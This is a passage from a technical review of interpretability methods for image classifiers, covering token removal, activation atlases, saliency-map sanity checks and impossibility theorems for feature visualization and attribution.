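Token removal relies less on interpreting internal features. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues remove one of the 196 tokens at a time and record how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls. Occlusion is similar but covers parts of the image with grey or black squares, which can themselves change the prediction. In one example, covering parts of a corgi photograph made a ResNet-50 label it "doormat", while a transformer still recognised the dog with the corresponding tokens removed.

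The team then compares the tokens' influence with a box that a person has drawn around the object. Their preferred score is

(largest influence of a token outside the box) / (largest influence of a token inside the box)

A score above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside the box. The score was computed for three transformers of the same design on the ImageNet validation photographs, except for 11,221 whose box covered almost the whole image. One transformer was trained with labels, and the other two were pretrained without labels by different methods. On the 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly, the average scores were 0.64 for the network trained with labels, and 0.35 and 0.68 for the other two. Networks of the same design can therefore differ considerably in how much they use the image outside the box.

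Some high scores came from watermarks. The classes with the highest scores were "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball", whose objects are usually tiny. Kang and colleagues conclude that the score is particularly good at detecting spurious cues around small objects, but small objects would get high scores even if the influences were random. If all 196 influences came from the same distribution, the largest would lie outside a 20-token box 90% of the time (176/196) and outside a 140-token box only 29% of the time (56/196). A fair comparison between classes would correct for the size of the box.

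The team looked at several hundred high-scoring photographs and found that some scores resulted from boxes that did not fit the object. For example, the box in one photograph of a rapeseed field covered only a few plants. Others came from near-identical classes, such as "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard". In such cases, the dataset's labels are at fault. The remaining causes were very small objects and other things that often appear with the object, such as players in photographs of sports equipment. In those photographs, the network may really have been relying on context.

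The method can also miss a cue that covers several tokens. If half a watermark is enough to identify the class, removing one token at a time may barely change the confidence, making the watermark seem unimportant. Removing groups of neighbouring tokens would help, but there are many more groups to test than single tokens.

Kang and colleagues also applied the method to mammograms. They trained three transformers to classify invasive breast masses and found images in which areas outside the breast, such as fat tissue in the chest, strongly influenced the prediction. This is a plausible fault, and removing the token tests its influence directly. But their examples were selected, so they don't show how common the problem is or whether it would cause errors on other patients. The score also misses irrelevant marks inside the breast, because it counts the whole breast as the correct region. They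 acknowledge that nobody has validated the scores against images with known spurious cues.

### Failures on images unlike the validation set

Tags, padding, side markers, graffiti and watermarks occur in data that developers already have, so an inspector can find them by looking at those images in a new way. A fault that affects only images unlike any in that data is harder to find.

Activation atlases, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues introduced in *Activation Atlas* (2019), offer one way to predict such a fault. The team ran about a million photographs through a convolutional network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. A layout algorithm placed similar activations close together on a map. The team then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and made a feature visualization of each average. The atlas also shows which cells most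 raise the score of a chosen class.

On the atlas for "great white shark", the researchers noticed a cell that looked like the stitching on a baseball. They predicted that adding a baseball could make the network classify an image as a shark, and pasted one into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's label changed to "great white shark". No validation photograph shows a whale next to a baseball, so the researchers had predicted out-of-distribution behaviour. They could do this from ordinary photographs because the dataset contains both baseballs and sharks, and the atlas showed that the network represents them in similar ways.

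A control with random patches would make such results more convincing. Casper and colleagues' results with SNAFUE show that many natural pictures can fool an ordinary network, so someone who tries enough patches will find one that works, even without an atlas. The atlas is valuable if patches chosen with it fool the network much more often than random ones do.

Interpretability agents automate the cycle of guessing and testing. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a vision-language model with tools for generating and editing images and running them through the network under inspection. Li and colleagues also applied their similar agent to CLIP and an ordinary object detector, and it reported dependencies that nobody had planted.

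An agent can test images outside the validation set, including ones that no dataset contains. But we can't infer from its success rate on planted dependencies how many natural ones it would find, since nobody has a complete list of them for an ordinary network. A language model also wouldn't easily guess that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale can make a classifier label it a shark.

Sparse autoencoders may be less suitable for unfamiliar inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that these autoencoders can reveal simple spurious cues but "often fail on OOD [out-of-distribution] data". Their evidence comes from language models. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found by training an autoencoder on chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. The features that an autoencoder finds depend on its training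 data, and an intervention that works on familiar inputs may have a different effect on new ones.

The same problem seems likely for images, though this evidence doesn't establish it. Training on ImageNet photographs doesn't push an autoencoder to learn a feature for a trigger that none of them contains. If the trigger appears later, the autoencoder must represent it with features for other things or leave it out of the reconstruction. Even on familiar images, the autoencoders in the residual replacement model could leave up to 15% of the variance unexplained. The circuits include this remainder as a separate node, so an inspector might notice that something unexplained had affected the prediction without being able to identify it.

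### How many faults the searches missed

The horse tag and the aeroplane padding show that visualization can find faults that accuracy measurements missed and, in the case of the padding, that manual inspection missed too. They don't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other faults those classifiers had. Researchers are also more likely to publish heatmaps that exposed a fault than ones that looked normal, so the published cases probably make the methods look more reliable than they are.

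Comparing independent searches of the same network could give a rough estimate of how many spurious cues both missed. Suppose one search finds 200 cues, another finds 100, and 60 appear on both lists. The second search has then found 30% of the cues on the first list. If it finds 30% of all cues, there are 100/0.3 ≈ 333 in total, and the two searches together have missed about 93.

The two examples from Chen and colleagues are far too few to support such an estimate, and they may not be typical. Both were already on the earlier list, so an estimate based on them would imply that the earlier search had missed nothing. Even complete lists would give too low a total if both methods found the same easy cues. People have to recognise and name a feature in both searches, so cues such as slight blur or a particular camera's colour balance could be missing from both lists.

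## What sanity checks and proofs say about trusting visualizations

An inspector may miss a fault because the cue is hard to recognise, or because the picture doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Sanity checks test for the second problem by changing the network or the input and measuring whether the picture changes. Proofs show the limits of what anyone could infer from a picture, however carefully they study it.

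### Heatmaps from a network with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known check, which is to replace a network's weights with random numbers. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so if the heatmap for an image looks the same afterwards, it can't have contained any of that information.

The largest test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. It randomized the network's weights in 17 steps, starting at the output, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps barely changed, even when the whole network was random.

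With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, and the order of the pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But when the team kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by the image's difference from the baseline, which turns even random gradients into a speckled copy of the photograph. Ignoring the sign therefore makes a meaningless heatmap look more convincing, even though it helped gradient-based methods locate triggers in Yang and colleagues' benchmark.

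In a second check, the team shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and clothing images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks hadn't learned what distinguishes a zero from a seven. Their gradient maps differed considerably from those of properly trained networks, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so an inspector could easily have mistaken the heatmap for a sensible explanation.

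### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that the method partly reconstructs the input image and, under certain conditions, does so even when the network's weights are random.

A rough explanation is that when only a network's upper layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the photograph's edges and textures. The random layers send each lower unit a signal that is positive about half the time, and guided backpropagation lets the positive signals through. Wherever many units are active, some will receive a positive signal, so the heatmap shows the local pattern regardless of the class. This would also explain why the method gave Selvaraju and colleagues nearly the same map for "boxer" and "tiger cat".

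Edges can appear even when the lowest layer is random. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter *w* over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

Σₖₘ a(i + k, j + m) × w(k, m)

where *k* and *m* run from −1 to 1, and *a* is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region, all the units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the value changes. Any filter can therefore draw edges, whether or not it has learned anything. The team suggests that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

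In Denain and Steinhardt's comparison, guided backpropagation nevertheless detected some subtle anomalies. The two results are compatible because the anomaly score can reflect differences that are too small for a person to notice in a single heatmap.

### Passing the randomization check

A method can pass the weight-randomization check and still be useless. For example, a method that produced random noise, with a different pattern for every set of weights, would pass. Randomizing all the weights also changes the network far more than most faults do. Grad-CAM's output changes under this check, but it missed most of the subtle anomalies in Denain and Steinhardt's experiment.

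The result can also depend on the similarity measure. Grad-CAM clearly passed by rank correlation, but its heatmaps stayed about as similar to the originals by SSIM as those from guided backpropagation, possibly because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a new kind of vision transformer and found more similarity with the Pearson correlation than with the rank correlation. Researchers who want to call a method sound should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

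*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the check and found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomization. It also suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, and mentions a dependence on the randomization technique. If random networks have noisier gradients, a gradient map could pass the check partly because the new heatmap is noise, which doesn't prove that the original was accurate. The 2018 team, however, obtained identical results with two different distributions of random weights.

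### How a network processes a feature visualization

Feature visualizations need a different check, because they are supposed to show what a unit responds to in general. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reason in *Don't trust your eyes* that if a synthetic image of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

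They tested this on Inception-V1, an earlier relative of Inception v3. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. Photographs of the same class provided an upper baseline and photographs of different classes a lower one. The normalised similarity is

(s_vis − s_other) / (s_same − s_other)

where s_vis is the average correlation between a visualization and photographs of its class, s_same is the average for two photographs of the same class, and s_other is the average for two photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that the network processes the visualization as it would another photograph of that class, and 0 means that the visualization resembles the class no more than an unrelated photograph does. Comparing every pair of validation photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years, so the team sampled ten classes,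 with ten visualizations each.

The normalised similarity was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for real cats as the activations for pizzas or aeroplanes were. The similarity rose in the last third. Low similarity in the earliest layers might be harmless, since an image can show a cat in strange colours, but it continued into the middle layers, which respond to more complex patterns.

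The team's conclusion that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images seems somewhat too strong. Two photographs of cats may share sofas and carpets as well as cats, so a visualization that showed only the cat would score below 1 even if it were accurate. The team also tested only visualizations of one network's class outputs, so the results could differ for inner units or other network designs.

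Any unusual image might fail this test. To check, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other photograph collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike than visualizations and ImageNet photographs were, except in the last few layers. However, this compares unusual photographs with each other. Comparing sketches of cats with photographs of cats would be a better control, because it would show how much a change of style reduces similarity.

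The result means that a strawberry in the visualization of "goose" gives an inspector a reason to test strawberries, but is not evidence that strawberries affect the label of ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using these images to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis. The failed check matters less when searching for triggers, because an image with a trigger is itself unusual, and synthesised images did help people identify planted triggers.

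A visualization that passed the check could still mislead. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, a unit responds only to grass, but its visualization shows realistic cows on grass because the training photographs did. The network would process this image much like a photograph of a cow, so the check would not detect the spurious cue. They also show that people with access to a network can make its visualizations unrelated to its behaviour on ordinary images, so visualizations are weak evidence when the developer isn't trusted.

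### What the extremes of a function leave open

The same team asked whether a better form of feature visualization could be reliable. They treat a unit as a function *f* that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualization, which supplies the images with the lowest and highest activation and both activations:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

A person or program then uses Φ(*f*) to predict *f*(*x*) for every other image *x*, and the error is the largest gap between prediction and truth. Always guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max keeps this error to at most (f_max − f_min)/2 without looking at the visualization or *x*. A visualization is useful only if it lets the predictor guarantee a smaller error.

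For an unrestricted function, it doesn't. Whatever rule one uses to make predictions, and whatever *f* is, there is another function *f*′ with the same Φ for which the error is at least (f_max − f_min)/2. A small example uses an "image" with one pixel of brightness *x* between 0 and 1:

f₁(x) = 0.02x + 1.96 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1.98x − 1.96 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at *x* = 0.5, the first is 0.01 and the second is 0.99. Someone who sees only the extremes can't tell whether a medium-grey pixel barely activates the unit or activates it almost fully.

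The functions in this example are simple, so restricting *f* to simple functions doesn't help much. Geirhos and colleagues prove the same result for neural networks, networks trained to minimise average error, functions made of straight pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall. Convex functions, which curve only upwards, allow a somewhat better guarantee, but the error can still be a quarter of the range.

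Even a linear function of two pixels can have an ambiguous visualization. Suppose that one unit computes 0.99*x*₁ + 0.01(1 − *x*₂) and another computes 0.01*x*₁ + 0.99(1 − *x*₂). The first responds mainly to a bright left pixel and the second to a dark right pixel, but both have the same visualization, bright on the left and dark on the right. When both pixels are bright, the first unit's activation is 0.99 and the second's is 0.01. Similarly, if a visualization shows both an object and its usual background, an inspector can't tell from it which of the two the unit mainly responds to.

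Reliable prediction is possible for constant functions and for linear functions of a single input, where two points determine the whole line. The team also considers an easier task, predicting only whether *f*(*x*) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is possible if *f* can't change too quickly and the inspector knows the limit. In the one-pixel example, a maximum slope of 1 would leave only the straight line from 0 to 1. Inspectors rarely know such a limit for a real network, and it would have to be small to be useful.

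### The same attribution for different behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a similar result for heatmaps from methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output, if there are several baseline images). It is linear if, whenever a network only adds up separate contributions from each pixel, a pixel's attribution depends only on its own contribution. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

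Suppose that a network adds a contribution *h*(*x*) from one pixel to contributions from all the others. With a black baseline, the formula for integrated gradients gives this pixel

x × ∫₀¹ h′(αx) dα = h(x) − h(0)

The attribution therefore depends only on the contribution at the pixel's current brightness and at black. The table compares four possible contributions for a pixel of brightness 0.8, with the rest of the network held the same.

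| Contribution h(x) | Attribution at 0.8 | Contribution at 0.7 | Effect of slight darkening |
|---|---|---|---|
| the smaller of x and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | none |
| x/2 | 0.4 | 0.35 | score falls |
| x − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.50 | score rises |
| 0.4 for every x | 0 | 0.40 | none |

The first three networks have identical heatmaps, although slightly darkening the pixel affects each one differently. The heatmaps of the first and last networks differ, even though both networks behave identically at every brightness above 0.4. A gradient map would do better here, because the slopes at 0.8 are 0, 0.5, −1 and 0.

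The general theorem concerns someone who uses a heatmap to decide which of two behaviours a network has near the input, such as whether it responds to a watermark's pixels. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising that the network responds, and specificity is the probability of recognising that it doesn't, each for the network where the person does worst. For any complete and linear method,

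specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1. The proof relies on the freedom in the table, where for any behaviour near the input, one can choose the network's behaviour further away so that the attribution takes any desired value. Large enough ReLU networks are flexible enough to do this. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, but it doesn't apply to gradient maps or Grad-CAM, which are not complete.

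However, the integrated gradients attributions in the table correctly show the effect of turning the pixel black, which would lower the score by 0.4 in the first three networks and leave it unchanged in the last. If an inspector wants to know what would happen without a hospital tag, this may be more relevant than the effect of slight darkening. But the attributions aren't guaranteed to match the effect when pixels interact, and removing a tag from an X-ray would normally reveal grey tissue, not black.

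Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour directly by running the network on altered inputs. Suppose the network's output can't change faster than its input, and we want to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random changes would detect such an effect with a probability of at least 92%. If ten pixels may change together, there are many more combinations, so a 90% probability requires about 20,000 runs. An inspector who already suspects a tag can skip this search and calculate the spurious score.

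### What people can predict from the pictures

Proofs about every possible function leave open whether visualizations help people with actual networks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on feature maps throughout Inception-V1. Participants saw synthetic images that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two photographs activated it strongly. For comparison, they also did the task with photographs in place of the synthetic images.

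| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 10 people | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak examples | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strong example | 64% | 73% |

Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. If people in the first experiment guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 64% of cases with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people in the second experiment, so training alone may not remove the difference between synthetic images and photographs.

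The photographs had an advantage because they resembled the images that people had to judge. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want to understand how networks respond to natural images. This is reasonable for cues that appear in the available photographs, such as graffiti on freight cars, but photographs cannot replace feature visualizations in a search for an unknown trigger.

The task was also made easier by the choice of photographs, because one activated the feature map very strongly and the other very weakly. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) used a harder task. Participants predicted how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation, which is closer to deciding whether a network relies on an object or its background. They were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations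 and 60% without any visualization. Other kinds of visualization, including simple ones, worked about as well as feature visualizations.

Neither study asked people to find a faulty network. Borowski and colleagues point out that their task doesn't measure how useful the images are for comparing networks. A small gain in predicting one unit's response could still be valuable if it led an inspector to a trigger, but the inspector would also have to choose the right unit among thousands.

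### Worst cases and trained networks

The main objection to both proofs is that they concern the worst case. They show that for every network an inspector interprets correctly, there is another with the same visualization and different behaviour, but they don't establish how often training produces the second one. Normal training may favour functions for which the obvious interpretation is correct, which is why Borowski and colleagues' participants could do better than chance without contradicting the theorem.

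Geirhos and colleagues accept that theirs is a worst-case analysis. But they argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, and that an inspector has no known way to tell in advance whether a given network is misleading. Calculating how often misleading networks occur would require a much better theory of what training produces.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, using functions of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x* with a random *a*. Under their assumptions about the baseline, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign at *x* = 1 at least a quarter of the time. There is no particular reason to think that these very simple functions resemble the ones image classifiers learn.

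They therefore also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, they changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether heatmaps predicted which changes affected the output most. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing. The theorem doesn't cover gradient maps, SmoothGrad or LIME, but they were also close to random guessing on these datasets. On tabular data, where the networks may be simpler, these three methods sometimes did much better.

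The image result is a reason not to read meaning into single pixels, but it applies less to tags and patches, because one pixel rarely matters much to a classifier and an inspector looks for bright regions. Heatmaps of trained networks can also contain information about a fault even though no theorem guarantees it, as they did for Cardozo and colleagues' second classifier.

Developers might avoid the worst cases by building networks that are easier to visualize. Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 84 units of Inception-V1 by optimizing photographs to activate each unit more strongly and measuring how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People found units easier to interpret when the gradient turned less at the start, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. But another measure of how straight the optimization path was did not correlate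 significantly with interpretability, and the team calls the evidence preliminary.

Making a network larger or more accurate doesn't seem to make it easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared networks in experiments with people and found no improvement in interpretability from a larger network, more training data, or a different architecture or training scheme. They conclude that developers have to design for interpretability explicitly. That could help a developer who expects to inspect a network later, but not someone who receives an ordinary finished classifier.
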